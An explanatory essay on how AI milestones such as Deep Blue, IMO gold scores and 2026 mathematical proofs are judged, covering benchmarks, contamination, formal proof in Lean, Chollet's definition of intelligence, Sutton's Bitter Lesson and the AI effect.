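# How AI milestones are judged: narrow results, general capability and public significance

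## What benchmarks, milestones and narrow systems are

An AI milestone is a publicly reported first, such as a machine winning a contest or solving a famous problem. The best-known early case is the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. The latest is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which settled a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Observers have long disagreed about what such events show. Some treat them as turning points, while others attribute them to raw computing speed or to training for the test. Both groups use the same few terms but often mean different things by them.

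A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. TerminalBench, for example, consists of jobs done at a computer's command line. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on 86 of these jobs. Automatic tests marked each job as a pass or a fail. Other benchmarks, such as HealthBench, allow partial credit. HealthBench covers medical conversations and uses marking schemes that physicians designed.

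A milestone happens once, whereas a benchmark can be run many times and yields a score each time. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) called it the first time that AI had solved a prominent open problem on its own, and that claim to be first makes the event a milestone. A benchmark result can also be a milestone if a system reaches a score that no earlier system had reached.

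A narrow system is built or tuned for one kind of task. Deep Blue, for example, only played chess. General capability is ability that carries over to many tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Interest in general capability grew partly out of narrow successes. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and it caught on because it shifted attention from single games to competence across many domains.

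In practice, the line between narrow and general depends on how much preparation went into a result. OpenAI described the model behind the Erdős result as general-purpose. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, given it extra software to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at that problem in particular. A system may meet some of these conditions but not others.

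A general-purpose system can be much better at some tasks than at others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the abilities of such systems as "jagged": early in 2026 the leading ones could score at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions, yet a pop-up advertisement on a website could make them fail an entire task.

### Search, computation and leaked answers

Brute force means finding an answer mainly by trying many candidates and checking them. A thief who opens a three-digit combination lock by trying the 1,000 settings in turn uses brute force. The method needs a way to produce candidates and a quick, reliable way to recognise the right one, both of which are easy with the lock. In chess or mathematics there are too many candidates to list, so even a program that searches heavily needs some guidance about where to look, and few real systems are pure brute force.

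Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training. For language models, it is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, typically has a limit of about one million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, raised the limit to ten million and found that scores kept improving well past the usual limit. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

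A model can use the same number of tokens at test time for one long line of reasoning, in which it finds and corrects its mistakes, or for many short, independent attempts, any one of which might succeed. Only the second approach resembles brute force, so a large amount of test-time compute does not by itself show that a model used brute force.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Worked solutions to old mathematics olympiad papers, for example, are widely available online. A model trained on them may reproduce a solution from memory, so a high score on an old paper is weak evidence that it could have found the proofs itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers do not track or disclose this overlap, so outsiders often cannot tell how much it has raised a score.

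The usual defence is to write new questions. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level questions using their models. Mathematicians had picked the questions because they were unlikely to be in any training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

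### Formal proof in Lean

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians check them. A formal proof is one that a computer can check. The most widely used language for writing formal proofs is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013 while at Microsoft. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

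Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is a convenient example. The Lean version amounts to the statement that for every whole number *n* there is a prime *p* with *p* ≥ *n*. The proof multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* and adds 1. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so none of those numbers divides it. The result must have a prime factor, which is therefore larger than *n*. A reader accepts this in a minute, but in Lean the author must also justify the claim that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, usually by citing an entry in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have formalised.

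Deeper theorems take much longer to formalise. The prime number theorem, for example, describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Volunteers had been working through it piece by piece at weekends before participants at a workshop formalised it. The volunteers followed a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

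The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. A flawless proof of a badly worded statement proves the wrong thing, so people still have to read the statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for both the statement and the proof when they certified the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

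### Why contests became tests for machines

Unlike a fixed benchmark, a contest for people uses new problems each year, which removes the simplest kind of contamination. In 2026 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad also withheld the problems from technology firms until the human contestants had sat the exam, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

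Contestants also have to construct their answers rather than choose from options, and a lucky guess earns nothing. One problem from the 1987 olympiad requires a proof that, for every *n* of 3 or more, one can place *n* points in the plane so that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a proper triangle with a rational area. Graders can still agree on the marks. Members of OpenAI's olympiad team said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that readers reach consensus on a proof more easily than on a poem.

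Finally, a contest comes with human scores. Hundreds of people attempt the same problems under the same rules, so a newspaper reader can compare a machine's result with theirs without knowing any of the mathematics.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO, began in 1959 and is open to contestants under 20 who have not started university. Each country enters a team of six, but the contestants work alone. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The subjects are algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory, and no problem requires calculus. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, the top half of contestants receive medals, and about 8% receive gold. Seven of the 666 contestants in 2026 had full marks. Because medals depend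 on rank, the points needed for gold change from year to year. When a company reports a "gold-medal score", it means that its system earned at least as many points as human contestants needed for gold that year.

Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, was a founder of the IMO Grand Challenge, which aimed to build an AI that could win a gold medal in the contest. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, he called IMO problems the hardest that smart people can learn to solve "somewhat reliably". Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem and return its proof in Lean rather than prose, to avoid arguments over marking. Lean's kernel had to be able to check the proof within ten minutes.

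In 2020, the team planned to have mathematicians write formal proofs of past problems, extract the strategies that made those proofs work, and train a system to search for a winning combination of them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a team member who had won gold at the 1987 olympiad, said the hope was that a computer would have "thousands and thousands of ideas" and reject them until it hit on the right one. De Moura estimated that Lean would "probably" score zero that year.

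Five years later, Google DeepMind reached gold with proofs in ordinary prose, and a participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) remarked that the assumption of a formal system had turned out to be weak. Harmonic's system Aristotle also won gold that month, with formal proofs in Lean, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

In a programming contest, contestants receive several problems and have a few hours to solve them. For each problem, they write a program that must turn any valid input into the correct output within set limits on running time and memory. A judging computer runs every submission on test inputs that the contestants cannot see, and the ranking depends on how many problems each contestant or team solves and how quickly.

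The people who set contest problems already know the solutions. An open problem is one that nobody has yet solved, so no solution can have leaked into the training data, though the data may well contain the ideas needed to build one. Open problems also have no human scores for comparison. The nearest substitute is how long people have tried to solve them, which companies do cite. For example, the problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade.

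### Chronology

- May 1997: Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one.
- February 2022: DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for contest problems.
- 25 July 2024: Google DeepMind (2024) announced a silver-medal score at the IMO by its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.
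- July 2025: Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the IMO, with five of the six problems solved.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- July 2026: The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks at the IMO.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published its ten results on long-open problems.
- 8 September 2026: In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company released a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.
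- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, by the count in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

### Four ways to rate a milestone

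People disagree about what makes one of these events significant and how much it should change anyone's view of what AI can do. They often agree on all the facts in the list but apply different standards to them.

Judging a milestone by method means giving more weight to an answer reached through reasoning that would work elsewhere than to one reached through massive search or special preparation. Judging by consistency means that whatever people accepted as a sign of intelligence before a machine managed it should still count afterwards. Judging by surprise means considering how much sooner the milestone came than informed forecasters expected. Judging by consequence means considering what it changes in science, work or daily life, regardless of how the machine did it or who predicted it.

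## The view that the method decides what a result shows

When two systems pass the same test, one may have worked out the answers while the other had them stored. People who judge a milestone by its method would give the second system's result less weight. Much of the case for doing so is older than today's language models, and some of it is older than Deep Blue.

### A machine that answers from a list

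In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass such a test with no intelligence at all. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

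People are easy to fool, which is a known weakness of the test. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, looked for words such as "father" and answered with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block set this weakness aside by supposing that someone could define exactly what makes a reply sensible. He then asked whether a machine that always replied sensibly would have to be intelligent.

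Block's machine works from a list of conversations. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers writes out the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. The judge answers, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

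Such a machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until people learn his method.

Block's argument rules out one kind of process, the retrieval of answers that somebody else worked out. It does not require a machine to think as humans do, and he would still call Martians intelligent if they turned out to reason by quite different mechanisms. He also thought that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, rather than merely echoing its designers. Contamination can lead a language model to retrieve answers in much the same way, and nobody could tell from its test scores.

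### Whether such a list could exist

Block considered the objection that his list would be impossibly long. On a rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word English sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the length did not matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

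Someone judging a real machine, however, needs to consider only machines that could exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed this distinction in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A lookup table for conversation grows exponentially, because each further sentence multiplies the number of entries. Aaronson described how other writers had replied to a related thought experiment by arguing that a program compact enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it could converse so well. He found the reply extremely interesting but took no position on whether efficiency could be what separates a mind from a lookup table.

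Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out how soon a real lookup table would fail. He set a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the information the universe can hold. A conversation that carries 670 bits can go in 2⁶⁷⁰ different ways, more than that limit. English carries about one bit per character, so 670 bits comes to about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of 800 words would be enough to exceed the limit.

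A judge can try only a few of these conversations, so Shieber added an argument about sampling. Suppose the judge draws openings at random from all the possible ones, and the machine copes with three-quarters of those drawn. The machine might have been lucky and be able to cope with fewer than half of all openings. The chance of such luck is about 1 in 500 after 100 draws and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000. A modest sample can therefore show that a machine copes with a very wide range of openings, and a table that could handle so many would not fit in the universe.

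Shieber accepted that Block was right as a matter of logic. He claimed only to have defeated this one argument against the test, and left open that another might succeed. He also granted that method matters, by adding a condition that the machine must not rely on vast storage. Their disagreement is over whether an observer can learn the method from outside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

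What an AI milestone shows depends largely on how open-ended the test is. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so a table with 19,683 entries covers every position. A fixed benchmark may need even fewer entries. If the questions have leaked, 86 stored solutions would be enough for the 86 TerminalBench jobs. Shieber's argument works only when the machine's builders cannot foresee the questions. He pointed out that a judge who keeps to topics the builders prepared for will get a transcript as impressive as a genuine one. Only the judge knows how the questions were chosen, so most people, who hear about a milestone second-hand, cannot tell the difference.

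### Success in a restricted domain

A system may do more than look up answers and still be no closer to general intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern across the young field, with dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

Machine translation was his clearest case. Researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries, and many felt that a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel later explained that researchers had solved a large number of problems, but only the simplest ones. Over ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research without getting good automatic translation.

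Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A reviewer praised the program and said the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, in about AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not doing so. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues.

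Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Bar-Hillel. People who make it count the problems already solved and assume the rest are of the same kind. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on.

He also held that digital computers could not carry out certain human forms of thinking, a claim that has held up much less well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert objected that failing to imagine how an algorithm could do something is no reason to believe that none can. Computers did eventually win at chess and prove important theorems, though decades later than Simon expected. Dreyfus's objection to the inference still stands, because the programs of the 1950s did not reliably show how much work remained.

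### Skill that builders can buy

François Chollet, then at Google, explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why people read too much into such successes. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine that became good at chess in some other way.

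According to Chollet, builders can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. He imagined a program that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would still fail in a situation unlike those it had stored.

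His real example was OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found reliable ways to beat it.

People can also gain some skill through intensive training. *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a 2026 blog post by someone who grew up in China, describes olympiad contestants there who skipped most of their ordinary schooling to train. Their medals may be weaker evidence of general ability than those of contestants who trained very little.

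Chollet accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. Someone who only wants a strong chess opponent has no reason to care how the program works. The problem arises when people treat the score as evidence about other tasks.

### Chollet's definition, term by term

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program that the learner produces. After practising a task, the learner produces a program for it that must handle new situations without further help. For example, the learner might be a procedure for training neural networks, and the program might be a network that plays one game.

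In outline, each task adds this amount to the learner's score:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The terms have the following meanings:

- The scope is the set of tasks over which the formula takes an average. Chollet thought that no system could be intelligent at everything, so he proposed using tasks that matter to humans.
- The value of the skill combines the level that the finished program must reach with how much people care about that task.
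- The curriculum is the course of practice. A learner may do well with one curriculum and badly with another, so the formula weights each by its probability. A curriculum that does not lead to the required skill adds nothing.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the learner has before it starts to practise.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and that the learner has not yet absorbed. Pure repetition does not count against a fast learner, but a slow learner that still needs it does pay for it.
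- Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations call for something that neither the priors nor the simplest successful behaviour in practice would supply.

Chollet illustrated generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. Preparing for unknown cases makes a program longer, and a task that never requires such preparation has a generalisation difficulty of zero.

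Chollet measured priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using the lengths of computer programs. The complexity of a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The distance from what a learner already has to the solution is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution from what the learner has. He expressed all three quantities relative to the complexity of the full solution.

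Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and that two learners both reach the required skill. The first starts with 100 of those bits and gets 400 from practice, so it has to make up the remaining 500 itself. Its generalisation difficulty divided by its priors and experience is 500 ÷ 500, or 1. The second starts with 700 bits, because its builders wrote most of the solution into it. It gets 200 from practice and makes up 100, which gives 100 ÷ 900, or about 0.11. Their finished programs are equally good, but on this task the first learner counts as nine times as intelligent. (The three parts need not add up so neatly in general.)

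Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide to designing tests and said that other definitions might be equally valid. His own test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each has its own rule, which the solver must work out from about three examples. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

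The formula accounts for information but not computation. A learner that tried a billion candidates would not score lower for it, so the definition does not by itself justify discounting brute force. Chollet mentioned efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions. These could change the ranking considerably. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

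Other critics question the definition itself. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. If so, a low score would be as hard to interpret as a high score at chess.

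### The case for sheer computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton gave a reason not to look down on heavy computation. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers can gain an advantage during a single project by building in what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

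Chess is one of the examples in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. Sutton called them bad losers for dismissing the result as brute force. He drew the same lesson from Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

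If Sutton is right, a win by heavy computation is a more promising sign of future progress than its critics admit, because the same method may solve the next problem once computation is cheaper. The winning system may still be narrow, however. Search works on many problems, but Deep Blue could apply it only to chess. Sutton was asking which kind of research succeeds in the long run, whereas Chollet was asking how to measure a given system's intelligence.

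Sutton and Chollet partly agree. Sutton wanted systems that can make discoveries as people do, instead of containing what people have already discovered, and Chollet gave little credit for knowledge that engineers had put in. But Chollet recommended building in some basic assumptions about objects, goals, numbers and space, which humans seem to have from birth, while Sutton thought building in people's ideas of how they think does not work in the long run.

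### The discount in numbers

Probability gives the clearest reason for discounting. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of having general capability, or odds of 1 to 9. A general system would have a 90% chance of passing a certain test, and a narrow system would have a 5% chance.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general and 900 narrow. Ninety of the general systems and 45 of the narrow ones would pass. General systems would account for 90 of the 135 passes, so a pass raises the probability of general capability from 10% to 67%.

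If researchers instead know of a narrow method that passes the test with probability 0.8, and any narrow system would use it, then 720 of the 900 narrow systems pass. General systems account for 90 of the 810 passes, so a pass raises the probability that a system is general to only 11%. The score is the same, and a general system is as likely to achieve it as before, but the narrow method is now another good explanation for it.

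The calculation multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two chances of passing. In the first case the ratio is 0.9 to 0.05, or 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. In the second case the ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1, which hardly changes the odds.

The observer often does not know whether a narrow system would have had such a method. If the observer considers both possibilities equally likely, a narrow system's chance of passing is halfway between 0.05 and 0.8, and a pass raises the probability to 19%. A company that discloses how it prepared its system can therefore raise or lower that probability.

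A discounted pass still counts as evidence as long as a general system is more likely to achieve it than a narrow one. A second test can restore most of the lost weight if the narrow method doesn't help with it. A pass on a new test with the original chances of 0.9 and 0.05 would raise the probability from 11% to 69%. The size of the discount needs evidence too, such as a narrow system that has already passed. Otherwise a critic could explain away any result by supposing that some narrow method must exist.

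A commenter on an internet forum reasoned in much the same way, without the figures, after an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. One of the company's researchers had presented the result as progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The commenter accepted the score but not that interpretation. Mathematical proofs are in principle easy to check once they are in a formal language, and training might have used that. Specialised systems such as AlphaProof had also done well on olympiad problems. The commenter argued that general intelligence was sufficient to solve the problems but not necessary. The medal score therefore could not show whether the new technique would work everywhere or only where answers are easy to check.

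Others replied that these proofs ran to several pages and took experts a long time to grade, whereas a program can mark a numerical answer at once. One added that OpenAI's claim was more reasonable if the company had used little automatic checking in training. They thought a narrow method was less likely to have succeeded than the commenter supposed. The commenter still wanted to see how such a model would act on its own in real-world conditions.

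## The view that critics raise the bar after each success

Critics can have sound reasons to discount a result because of how a machine achieved it, but some observers think they do it mostly out of habit. These observers say critics treat a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine can do it, and then find reasons why it never was one. This is usually called the AI effect, and it is the main complaint of people who judge milestones by consistency.

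### Where the complaint comes from

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of early AI, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". O'Toole (2024) dates her sentence to 1979 in *Quote*, a short history of such sayings, and gives a forerunner from 1971, a remark attributed to Bertram Raphael that AI is a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer.

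The best-known version of this view is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter attributed it to the software designer Larry Tesler. Tesler wrote in his *CV* that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and for whom anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

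The misquotation changes the claim. Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a research field, and fields do lose their successes to other fields. Programs that factorise polynomials began as AI, but O'Toole notes that they now belong to the study of algorithms. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, made the same complaint. In the 2011 obituary *John McCarthy*, Meyer recalls hearing him say that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". O'Toole found no earlier record of the remark. Meyer's example was garbage collection, the automatic recovery of computer memory that a program no longer needs. It was once advanced AI and is now an ordinary part of a smartphone.

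A label can change in this way without anyone denying anything. Tesler's own wording is a more serious accusation, that people stop calling an ability "intelligence" because a machine has acquired it.

### Krašovec's case against the critics

The philosopher Primož Krašovec (2025) made that accusation at length in *The AI effect today*, where he argued that the denial always comes after the success. Normally someone sets a criterion and then checks whether a system meets it. With AI, he wrote, the order is reversed, and the criteria seem to be whatever AI cannot do at the time.

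His explanation starts from the idea that people know their own intelligence only through being aware of it, so they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness. They also attribute awareness to almost anything, including puppets and toys, which is harmless as long as they know they are pretending. Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist was simple enough for users to enjoy the illusion safely. A machine that behaves intelligently is more troubling, because if it is intelligent, it seems that it must also be aware, and people are sure that it is not. They escape the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent.

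This is a theory about critics' motives, which Krašovec supported by reading their work rather than by experiment. His main case is AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016. Before the match, people said that Go required something like artistic intuition, because there were too many possible moves to search. Afterwards, critics called Go a game with fixed rules, or explained the win as very large-scale statistics. The critic Meredith Broussard wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because it had no consciousness.

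Krašovec had a good answer to the remark about statistics. Billions of neurons fired in Lee Sedol's brain during the match, and nobody concludes from this that his play was merely neurochemistry. Describing a system's parts does not show whether the system as a whole is intelligent.

His claim about timing is weaker. McCorduck reported when the critics spoke, but not what each of them had believed beforehand. Krašovec's Go example has the same gap, because the people he cites for the earlier view of Go are not the critics he quotes from after the match. If one group says Go needs intuition and another later says it does not, public opinion seems to have shifted although nobody has changed their mind. To show that a critic moved the goalposts, one needs an earlier and a later statement from the same person.

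### What people expected of a chess champion

Chess has the longest record of such statements. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, describes how people had for centuries regarded the game as a summit of human thought. In the 1950s and 1960s, computer companies looked for chess players when they hired programmers. Herbert Simon, whose ten-year forecast of a computer champion had already failed, wrote with William Chase in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

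Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the same book that made Tesler's saying famous. He guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would be a general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who recalled the passage while thinking about Deep Blue, wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, if his memory was right.

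The mathematician Claude Shannon had been more careful in 1950, in the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He foresaw the argument 47 years before Deep Blue's victory, and he did not call either response unfair.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

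A chess program could in theory play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines. Ensmenger's figures are 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns in a typical master's game, which gives 38⁸⁴ lines, a number with 133 digits. So a program searches only a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is.

The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that gives each position a number. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adds a bonus for well-placed pieces. Positive totals favour White and negative totals favour Black.

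The program then works backwards using a method called minimax. Suppose White is considering two moves, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to White's knight move lead to positions worth +3 and −2, and the replies to White's bishop move lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the knight move is worth −2 and the bishop move 0. White should move the bishop, even though the knight move could lead to the highest score.

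A refinement called alpha–beta pruning saves work without changing the answer. If the program examines the bishop move first, it calculates that White can get 0. When it then finds the reply to the knight move worth −2, it can skip Black's other replies, because the knight move is already worse than the bishop move.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can miss a disaster one move later. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' own account, lists among the reasons for the machine's success a strong emphasis on search extensions, which follow selected lines deeper than the rest. The paper also lists a complex evaluation function, a chip designed for chess search, and the use of many such chips at once.

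According to Ensmenger, Deep Blue had 480 of these chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. For the first few moves of a game, Deep Blue could use a stored table instead of searching.

### The reaction in 1996 and 1997

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue 4 to 2 in February 1996, but he lost the opening game, in which the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate gain. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said it had given him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

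Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in their May 1997 rematch. *Newsweek* had billed the match as the brain's last stand, but some soon questioned what the result meant. A commentary in the Washington Examiner argued that computers do not reason or think, but "simply calculate". Its writer was still startled by how Deep Blue had played, and remarked that machines were not supposed to play that way. Time's *How hard is chess* distinguished solving one sharply defined problem from simulating thought in general.

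After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott told his university AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong and criticised people who explained away Deep Blue's victory by saying that it searched "blindly", without understanding the position. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron shows no more insight than one step of Deep Blue's search.

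He also asked how anyone knew that grandmasters did not examine 200 million sequences a second. People usually answered that grandmasters were not aware of doing this, but people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Suppose a grandmaster compares the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier, but is aware only of the right one coming to mind, which looks like insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, people could call it drudgery because they could read the full list.

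McDermott still thought Deep Blue barely intelligent, but for a different reason. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

IBM, which built Deep Blue, said in its website's list of frequently asked questions that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that its main method was one of the oldest in the field. He thought IBM was avoiding the term because years of broken promises had given it a bad name. If he was right, IBM's denial had more to do with marketing than with unease about machine awareness.

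### Why McCarthy was not impressed

In *AI as Sport*, published in Science in June 1997, McCarthy called Deep Blue's match "a major sporting event" and said that the pursuit of tournament wins had harmed scientific research. He might have been expected to welcome Deep Blue, because in 1968 he had bet that a computer would beat the chess master David Levy within ten years, and he lost only because he was too early.

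McCarthy thought chess programs had abandoned methods that harder problems would require. Human players consider only a few promising moves. Early programs did the same, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers had faster computers examine every move instead. McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had already failed in a similar position, but by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times.

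People also divide the board into regions, think about each one, and then consider how the regions interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He wrote that humans would play almost as well as before, while programs of the kind then in use could not search it deeply. Go already had this problem, with up to 361 possible moves in a position, and Go programs were weak.

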